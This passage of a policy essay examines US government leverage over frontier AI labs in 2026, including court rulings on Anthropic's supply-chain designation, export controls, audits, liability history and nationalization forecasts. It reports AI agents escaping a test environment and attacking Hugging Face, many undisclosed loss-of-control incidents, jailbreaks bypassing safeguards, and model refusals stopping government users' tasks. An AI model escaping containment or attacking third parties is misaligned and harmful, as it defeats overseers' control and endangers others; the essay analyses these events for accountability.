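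The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

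In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion focused on what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. The company trains its models to refuse certain tasks and follow written principles, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

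| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Measures reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the first designation | The second designation |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
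| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have been heard first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Measures canceled | Designation stands |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws. Anthropic could still count as "any person" who might manipulate a system even if it is not an adversary. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but those contractors can still use Claude in their other business.

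The two courts also read the same negotiations differently, so the wording of the statutes only partly explains their differences. Lin examined one refusal that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In her account, the overseas dispute came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use in question.

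Lin's view of the motive is convincing for the measures she reviewed. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and a ban on unrelated private business could not have made any military system safer. The majority's view is more convincing for the narrower measure, because a military that doubts whether a tool will work has a reason to stop using it, regardless of what its leaders post online. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead of a rarely used security law. But a section 4713 designation also keeps Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon, which ending the Pentagon's own contracts would not have done by itself.

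Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and outside critics have concentrated on the same issue. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The worry is reasonable because every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so a broad reading of the decision could let the Pentagon exclude almost any of them.

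On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government had until October 26 to appeal Lin's judgment, and Weinger reported in August that it was expected to do so (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

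### The June shutdown

The Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about who could use Anthropic's models. In early June the company released Fable 5, a publicly available model related to Mythos. Its safeguards sent questions about subjects like cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, only to selected institutions for cybersecurity work.

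On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that officials feared users could jailbreak the models, bypassing their safeguards. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, the company turned off both models worldwide, presumably because it had no quick way to sort users by nationality.

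The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers linked to China. It had never before used one to cut off every foreign national from a product that had been free of export controls.

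Anthropic considered the reported jailbreaks minor and said other companies' models had the same weaknesses. It warned that applying the standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier labs. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out a company it already disliked. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved, although it did so in response to a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

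Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to in return:

- It would look for security risks and address them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
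- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In 18 days, without spending procurement money, the Commerce Department had obtained promises covering models the company had not yet built.

AT&T's 1956 consent decree was a similar bargain, but a judge approved it and anyone could read it. Lutnick set out Anthropic's commitments in a letter, which the public knows about because Reuters saw it.

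### Voluntary testing

In June Trump also signed an executive order creating a more regular process. Developers may offer the government their "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, so labs can legally decline to take part.

By late summer the program was running, but little about it was public. On August 27, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had taken a key role in the testing. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Earlier that month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described separate talks between the White House and companies on secret safety measures. It also reported that lawmakers had criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc."

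Thirty days of testing lets officials examine a model themselves instead of relying on the seller's briefing, which the 2025 agreements mostly did not. The NSA also has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability, but it is not a neutral examiner because, as a spy agency, it may want to use a capable model to break into computers.

The June shutdown also made the program less voluntary in practice. Labs know that the Commerce Department can order a model off the market days after launch, badly damaging their business and reputation. Showing the model to the government first is an easy way to reduce that risk. Altman said the arrangements for GPT-5.6 weren't "quite the process that we think is optimal," but OpenAI followed them.

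### What each government power can obtain

The government used or threatened four different powers in these conflicts.

| Power | Use in 2026 | What it can obtain | What it cannot obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | OpenAI's February amendment | Access, technical help and whatever inspection the lab accepts | Terms that a lab refuses to sell on |
| Exclusion | The supply-chain-risk designations | Removal of a supplier from Pentagon systems, including through subcontractors | The excluded model, or an equally good replacement |
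| Compulsion | The threat to use the Defense Production Act | Perhaps priority access to an existing product | Willing work on a new one |
| Licensing | The June 12 export controls | A fast halt to sales, and concessions in return for lifting it | Permission to use the model as the military wishes |

Purchase is the weakest of these against a frontier lab, which depends far less on the Pentagon's money than Lockheed does.

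Exclusion hurts the government as well as the supplier. The Pentagon lost a model that its secretary had praised and had to remove it from working systems. The threat of exclusion may work better on the remaining labs than on the excluded one, since they have now seen what can happen to a lab that refuses. A lab that gives in for that reason may also become less willing to tell officials what its models do badly.

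Licensing was the most effective power because it applied to Anthropic's sales to everyone else. It is also the easiest to overuse. Anthropic had intended Mythos 5 for institutions looking for weaknesses in their own security, and none of them could get it for two weeks. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. Each use of the power gives foreign customers another reason to buy elsewhere, and licensing gives Washington no leverage over those who have already left.

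### May a supplier refuse?

The case for the Pentagon begins with the fact that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but did not elect Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. Thayer objects to a supplier becoming essential to a mission while keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

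The best support for this argument is Michael's description of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have involved a company executive in a decision that an officer might have only minutes to make. A military has good reason to reject such an arrangement, whatever it thinks of autonomous weapons.

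A limit is easier to defend when both sides know about it in advance, because the Pentagon then has time to find another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that he "had many other vendors to choose from." The government can still decide to use AI in autonomous weapons, and the company decides only whether its own model will be part of them. More than a dozen groups, including former service secretaries and retired senior officers, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, while Thayer filed the only one supporting the government. Their support shows that respect for military authority is compatible with letting a supplier refuse, though it does not show that Anthropic was right about the law.

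The defense of refusal depends on the military being able to turn to those other vendors. If only one lab could provide something the military badly needed, its refusal would in effect decide the policy. Anthropic may have come close to that position with Mythos in the spring of 2026, when agencies sought access to it within weeks of being told to stop using all Anthropic products.

The argument from elections is also stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance. If Anthropic is right that Congress did not foresee AI when it wrote the surveillance laws, then Congress has not yet decided whether to allow AI surveillance. The "any lawful use" clause, which appears to defer to Congress, would then leave that decision to the officials who want to do the surveillance.

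Both sides tried to settle this public question through contract terms, Hegseth with his January memo and Anthropic with its usage policy. Contracts are a poor way to make general rules. They bind only the parties that sign them, so when Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon could sign with OpenAI the same day. The parties can also change the terms in private, and the public learned of OpenAI's amendment through a lawsuit. The Americans a surveillance clause is meant to protect would ordinarily have no right to enforce it. Even Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the company's limits.

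A statute could bind every agency, whichever lab it bought from, and the public could read it. Congress would take longer to write one than a lab takes to release its next model, so it would do better to regulate uses of AI, such as compiling profiles of Americans or attacking without a person's approval, than particular kinds of AI. The statute could also give an inspector or a court the power to check compliance, which no supplier has been able to give them.

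## Who is held to account when work is contracted out?

Courts, Congress, auditors and the public can all demand explanations from a government contractor. A court can do so only when an injured person brings a legal claim. Congress can back its demand by cutting off money or passing a law. Auditors need the right to see the contractor's records, and the public depends on someone releasing them. The companies that ran Hanford faced all four about half a century after DuPont built the plant.

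### Hanford's neighbors go to court

Making plutonium at Hanford released radioactive iodine-131 into the air. It settled on pastures, and people consumed it in milk from cows that grazed there. In the late 1980s the Energy Department began estimating the doses and found that people had received possibly harmful amounts between 1944 and 1946. Thousands of people who had lived downwind then sued the companies that had run the site.

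*Federal Contractor Liability*, a 2011 law review note by Goetz, reports that the danger was already known. After General Electric took over from DuPont, it asked the government to let the used fuel cool longer before processing. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so an extra 40 days would have left only about 3 percent of it in the fuel. The government refused because waiting would have slowed plutonium production.

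The plaintiffs argued that DuPont was strictly liable. Under strict liability, a company engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. DuPont answered with the government-contractor defense, saying that it had followed government orders and kept its emissions within approved levels.

The Supreme Court had set out that defense in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia. His father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a company is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

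1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The company warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The law generally protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices, such as how much safety to give up for military performance. If juries could make manufacturers pay for those choices, manufacturers would raise their prices and the government would end up paying anyway. The duty to warn exists because a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping quiet.

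The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2008 that DuPont could not use this defense. The Price-Anderson Act had created a separate system for nuclear accidents. Nuclear power companies buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and the Energy Department indemnifies its own contractors. The money covers whoever is legally liable, so a defense that removed DuPont's liability would also have removed the neighbors' compensation.

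Much of the court's reasoning concerned timing. Judges assume that Congress considers well-established legal doctrines when it writes a statute, but the Supreme Court had recognized this defense only two months before Congress amended the act in 1988. A 1940 case protected contractors who had no discretion, but DuPont had plenty because nobody had ever built such a plant.

Goetz thinks the court was wrong. If the Army had run Hanford itself, it would have been immune, so she sees little sense in holding a company liable for doing the Army's work. Her objection is strongest for the cooling times, since the government set these against its contractor's advice. But the government had promised to cover DuPont's liability, so the ruling mainly affected whether injured people could recover anything. In 2005 a jury had awarded more than $500,000 in total to two of the first six plaintiffs to go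 to trial, both of whom had thyroid cancer. The last claims were settled in 2015.

### Defending a lawsuit with someone else's money

The indemnity covered legal fees as well as damages. By 1994 the government had paid $29.6 million to lawyers defending six Hanford contractors against the downwind residents, according to *Hanford*, Steele and Lynch's report for a newspaper in Spokane, Washington. A dozen law firms shared the work, one with 44 lawyers on the case. Another billed $1.75 a page for faxes, half of which it had sent between its own offices. GAO found that the Energy Department had no standards for acceptable legal costs.

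A smaller case at Hanford shows how the indemnity affected decisions. Tom Dellinger sued a contractor, ICF Kaiser, for wrongfully firing him, and offered to settle for $750,000. The department let the company decide, and it refused. Dellinger won at trial and again on appeal, and the final payment came to $982,922. Kaiser's lawyers charged another $696,934. Taxpayers covered both, a total of about $1.68 million. A company spending its own money might also have gone to trial, but it would have had a reason to compare the settlement offer with the likely cost of a trial.

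After an inquiry by Representative John Dingell's committee, the department cut the number of law firms on the residents' case from twelve to two and told its offices to settle early where possible. A government can indemnify contractors and still hold them accountable, but it has to supervise their legal defense as closely as it would supervise construction. Congress had also restored some of the missing deterrent in 1988 by letting the department fine indemnified contractors that break nuclear safety rules.

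Indemnities can be less secure than they look. In 1940 the government gave DuPont a similar promise for a munitions plant at Morgantown, West Virginia. Federal environmental officials sought cleanup money from the company in 1984. A trial court then refused to enforce the promise because it committed the government to unlimited spending that Congress had not approved, according to Route Fifty's *How an old contract came back to bite du Pont*. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2004, relying on a wartime statute. An agency that offered an AI lab an open-ended indemnity today would need similar authority from Congress.

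### Could an AI lab use the same defenses?

No known federal program indemnifies frontier labs in general, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear contractors. An individual contract might still include an indemnity, because a 1958 law lets the Pentagon and some other agencies cover unusually hazardous risks. This is hard to rule out because the labs' published contracts are heavily redacted.

*Boyle* would probably give a lab little protection for an off-the-shelf model. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has not really chosen the design of the escape hatch in that case, so the manufacturer cannot use the government's choice as a defense. A chatbot subscription looks much like that order. A lab that adapted a model to detailed Pentagon specifications would have a better case.

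*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, warns that protections written for conventional weapons can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated. The third condition in *Boyle* leaves that gap because it requires a company to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so a lab that tested its model less would have fewer to disclose. The proposal would require defense contractors to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and serious incidents. It would also let courts penalize companies that recklessly disregard warning signs.

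Foreign victims of a military strike would face a further obstacle. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and relatives of the dead sued the United States and the makers of the ship's air-defense system. The Ninth Circuit dismissed both claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. If other courts applied that reasoning to strikes involving AI, victims' families could not successfully sue either the Pentagon or its supplier.

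### California sues OpenAI

A lab has no government orders to cite when it harms someone in its own experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

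The suit relies on two general state laws, one against unfair business practices and the other against public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants binding orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be:

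80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI took in that much about every five minutes in July. A court could reach a much larger total by counting violations differently, for instance by including misleading statements to customers. The orders would matter more than the fine, because they could give a judge continuing authority over how the company tests its models, much as the consent decrees did with AT&T.

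OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations still await a trial, and Bonta has already had difficulty obtaining evidence. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can order a company to produce more, but only after a dispute that may last longer than the model in question is in use.

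### Senator Truman stops asking

During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste and fraud in military production. In June 1943 its staff asked about an enormous DuPont project near Pasco, Washington, where the government was buying land. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned Truman on June 17 and told him the project was part of a very important secret development. Truman answered, "you won't have to say another word to me," and dropped the inquiry.

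Complaints about waste at Hanford continued. In March 1944 Truman asked Stimson to let a committee representative inspect the site. Stimson refused and called Truman "a nuisance" in his diary. Truman did not get a full briefing on the bomb until April 1945, after he became president.

Stimson had a strong reason for secrecy, since a public hearing could have revealed to Germany what the United States was building. But secrecy also removed the most effective outside check on a contractor whose costs the government repaid in full, and it kept Hanford's neighbors from learning about the iodine.

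Congress still controlled the money. Officials had hidden the Manhattan Project's budget inside larger military appropriations, but in 1944 they told a few congressional leaders enough to keep the funds coming. Those leaders could have refused, and without appropriations the Army could not have kept paying DuPont's costs.

Congress cannot use control over spending to oversee a frontier lab in the same way, because private investors and customers pay for the lab's models. A lab does not have to justify a training run to an appropriations committee, which is where members usually learn what an expensive federal project is for. Secrecy kept Truman from seeing what public money was buying, whereas lawmakers today often have no public spending to investigate.

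Members of Congress can still summon private executives. In early December 2026, members of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a customer. Such hearings can embarrass a company, and a subpoena can compel it to testify, but Congress would have to pass a law to stop a dangerous model.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from late 2026, none of which is law yet. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

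| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government would control them |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and a power to block release |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Approval before any release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | A power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

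The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill would cover experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. The bill would replace some of the control Congress lost when the money became private, since officials could stop work they were not funding.

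It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That resembles the strict liability in the Hanford case, but without a government indemnity. Labs would have a strong incentive to be careful, although a small lab might be unable to pay for a large accident. Trahan has proposed a separate measure, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

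All three bills would let states keep stronger laws, so California could keep enforcing its own. The original FRONTIER Act, in July, aimed for uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

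The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, says in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

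### Inspectors by right and by invitation

Organizations that receive public money, such as prime contractors and federal research centers, usually have to let the government examine their records. A federal statute generally gives GAO access to records under Pentagon prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, but it exempts some companies that have not recently accepted a government audit, and officials can waive the requirement. These rights cover the work the government pays for, so an auditor who can trace all the spending on a $200 million prototype may still have no right to examine how the lab trained the model the prototype uses.

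The labs have given some outsiders much closer access, on terms the companies helped set. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

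OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners get their authority from the law and answer to a federal regulator, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them away. METR does have the advantage of being able to publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Redactions are reasonable when they hide a security weakness or a trade secret. They would do more damage if they removed the evidence for a safety concern, and outside readers have little way to tell which has happened.

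The White House is also encouraging private audits. In an accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). By contrast, the law requires financial audits of public companies, and since 2002 a federal board has inspected the auditing firms, although public companies, like the AI companies, choose their own auditors.

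In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to make audits mandatory and independent. Labs would then no longer be free to end an inspection, but Congress would still have to pay for good examiners.

### Fourteen months to see a contract

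The public saw much of the Pentagon's paperwork with the labs only because The Intercept sued for it. It worked with the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. The Intercept published its account of the papers in September 2026, about 14 months after the original agreements. Officials had since expanded the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but they redacted the descriptions of the additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

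Contracting adds commercial secrecy to classification as a reason to withhold information. An Army laboratory could classify its work, but it would have no commercial secrets to protect from competitors. The Freedom of Information Act also covers agencies rather than companies, so a reporter can request an AI lab's contract but not its internal safety tests, unless an agency holds a copy.

Gaps in accountability are most serious after someone dies. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part. He also said that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported in June.

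Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Newsweek reported in November that US officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Amodei's answer is plausible because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. But without that access, the company could not have given the public an explanation even if it had wanted to.

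### Does contracting spread blame or add checks?

The Minab case supports the complaint that contracting lets each party blame the others. The military can blame bad data or software, Palantir can blame the people who used its system, and Anthropic can say that it never saw the question its model answered. All three may be telling the truth. A family looking for an explanation would need records from all of them, and only the Pentagon can release most of those records.

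A single organization can hide a mistake more easily than two with different interests. Supporters of contracting can point to cases in which a separate organization noticed something that the people in charge had missed or ignored. Chicago's physicists reviewed DuPont's designs. General Electric asked for longer cooling times at Hanford. Hugging Face, which had no stake in OpenAI's experiment, told OpenAI that its agents had escaped.

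But separate organizations do not always have different interests. In 1943 Truman's committee reported that a Wright Aeronautical factory in Ohio had been shipping defective aircraft engines and that Army inspectors had approved them. The company wanted to sell engines and the Army badly needed them, so both had reasons to let poor ones through. It took a Senate committee, which had no production target to meet, to expose the problem.

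General Electric identified the danger from iodine and proposed a remedy, but it had no veto like the one Chicago held over DuPont's designs, and secrecy prevented it from warning the people who were drinking the milk.

On this evidence, contracting adds a useful check when the outside party can see the work, doesn't profit from approving it, and can either stop it or tell someone who can. METR's staff at Anthropic can see the work and perhaps don't profit from approving it. They can publish their concerns, but they have no known power to stop a model's release. In the Minab case, Anthropic was the outside party and could not see the work.

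## What do advocates and critics of these comparisons argue?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in spring 2024, published *Situational Awareness* that June. The essay predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner suggested that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might come to resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

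In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach describes the same plan as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history and contrasts it with Aschenbrenner's statement that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry." Describing the plan as nationalization is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Boeing, because shareholders still own Boeing but would not own a nationalized lab.

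The five largest defense contractors together receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. AI labs depend far less on Pentagon money, so they would need another reason to accept the terms that Boeing and Lockheed do. Financial trouble might be one. Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner nearly ruined the company, which needed a federal loan guarantee in 1971, as Dubach recounts. A lab that could no longer pay for its data centers might likewise accept conditions it would refuse today.

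Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The name is misleading, because the proposed method is closer to hiring prime contractors than to building another Hanford. The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the work top priority for supplies.

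Neither proposal has led to a government-run AGI project. Axios (2025) reported in February 2025 that both parties wanted to beat China but that the Trump administration and Congress planned little regulation of AI. That month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists his remark among many nuclear comparisons. The Genesis Mission followed in November, but it leaves companies to build the frontier models. Aschenbrenner could still be right, since the end of 2028 is two years away.

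### Control without a takeover

In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke thought a full government takeover of AI companies was unlikely because the companies were so large and so important to the economy. Instead, they expected the government to add controls one at a time as its security worries grew. It might monitor a lab's work, limit who could use a model, vet employees or buy shares. They called this process "soft nationalization."

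They mainly argued that a government can control a technology without owning it. Officials who worry about hacking and weapons can restrict those uses and leave a lab's office software alone. Ownership would bring lawsuits, enormous costs and responsibility for products that officials don't want to run. However, a government that believed a private lab was about to build something that could decide a war would probably find the money and legal authority to take it over.

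The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. It expects controls to arrive in three stages:

1. Officials learn what the labs are doing, through reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. Officials gain a say over who may use certain models and when labs may release them.
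3. Labs do classified work in secure facilities and give the government priority in a crisis.

The government would seriously consider an outright takeover only if these measures failed or a disaster struck. The essay predicts that the labs will end up resembling the defense industry, with private owners and growing ties to the state.

Events in 2026 did not follow this order. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models while prerelease testing was still voluntary, and labs were already doing classified work. Government power also shrank at times, as when the Pentagon pushed Anthropic away and Commerce soon lifted its controls. Cheng and Katzke's broader idea fits these events better, because officials gained influence over releases without buying a share of any lab.

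The Cairo Review essay also points to the cloud provider, a participant that the four older models lack. Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials about the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June order. A lab that rents its computers depends on a company that may notice problems and can report them, so that company may influence a release even though it didn't build the model and isn't part of the government.

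The prediction of soft nationalization is so broad that almost any new rule could confirm it. Defined loosely, the term would apply to AT&T for most of the twentieth century. Cheng and Katzke also deliberately gave no probabilities.

### A one-in-three chance

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, asked the narrower question of who would build the first AI that made research on better algorithms ten times faster. In principle, researchers could test for this speedup by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

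A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it chose. A project would not count if the president could halt a company's training run but never received the model, or if a law merely made the company hand over a copy afterward. The June 2026 shutdown would fail both tests, since the Commerce Department restricted access to finished models and did not take them over.

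Six professional forecasters and five policy experts took part in a three-hour online workshop. The experts had experience at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and AI companies. Each participant first privately gave a probability and their reasons, then saw the others' answers under pseudonyms. The organizers showed them data on 35 earlier American innovations and led a discussion before collecting final estimates.

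Assuming that such an AI first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, the participants gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance on average. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. The participants also estimated the chances of five forms that the project could take:

| Form | Chance | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
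| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rivals may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | Labs already want to build such an AI | Congress may be slow to fund it |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the researchers | Its laboratories are far behind in computing and talent |
| Nationalizing a lab partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Employees might resign |
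| Compelling a lab to do the work | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough | Labs are already trying to build it |

The organizers gave Lockheed's fighter jets as an example of the private-contractor form, which got only 9 percent. The arrangement Aschenbrenner had in mind would fall under this form if it meant a single company. They classed the Manhattan Project as a consortium. A national laboratory with a private operator would count as a government laboratory. Bell Labs' telephone research would fall outside all five forms, because the government neither directed it nor acquired the results.

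Past innovations suggested a higher figure. The government led 78 percent of the very expensive projects in the data and 57 percent of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, but only 23 percent of the important AI developments. A statistical model that treated all five categories of innovation as equally relevant gave 59 percent. The participants had good reason to stay below that, because governments have often paid for huge projects that companies could not afford, whereas investors are already paying for frontier AI.

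The workshop participants put the chance of a government-led project at one in three, but they were very uncertain. Their 90 percent ranges ran from 11 to 61 percent on average, and the discussion changed few minds. They also met before the government's confrontations with Anthropic in 2026. Their estimate is most useful as a check on confident predictions. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye concluded from the workshop that a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible and not even in the cards," but a one-in-three chance does not support that conclusion.

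The other 66 percent includes futures in which the government regulates labs heavily or acquires a model after a company has finished it, so it is not a forecast that labs will remain independent. The participants saw a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it. Congress and the public might then learn much less about the work than they would if a civilian agency ran it.

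### Is AI like the bomb?

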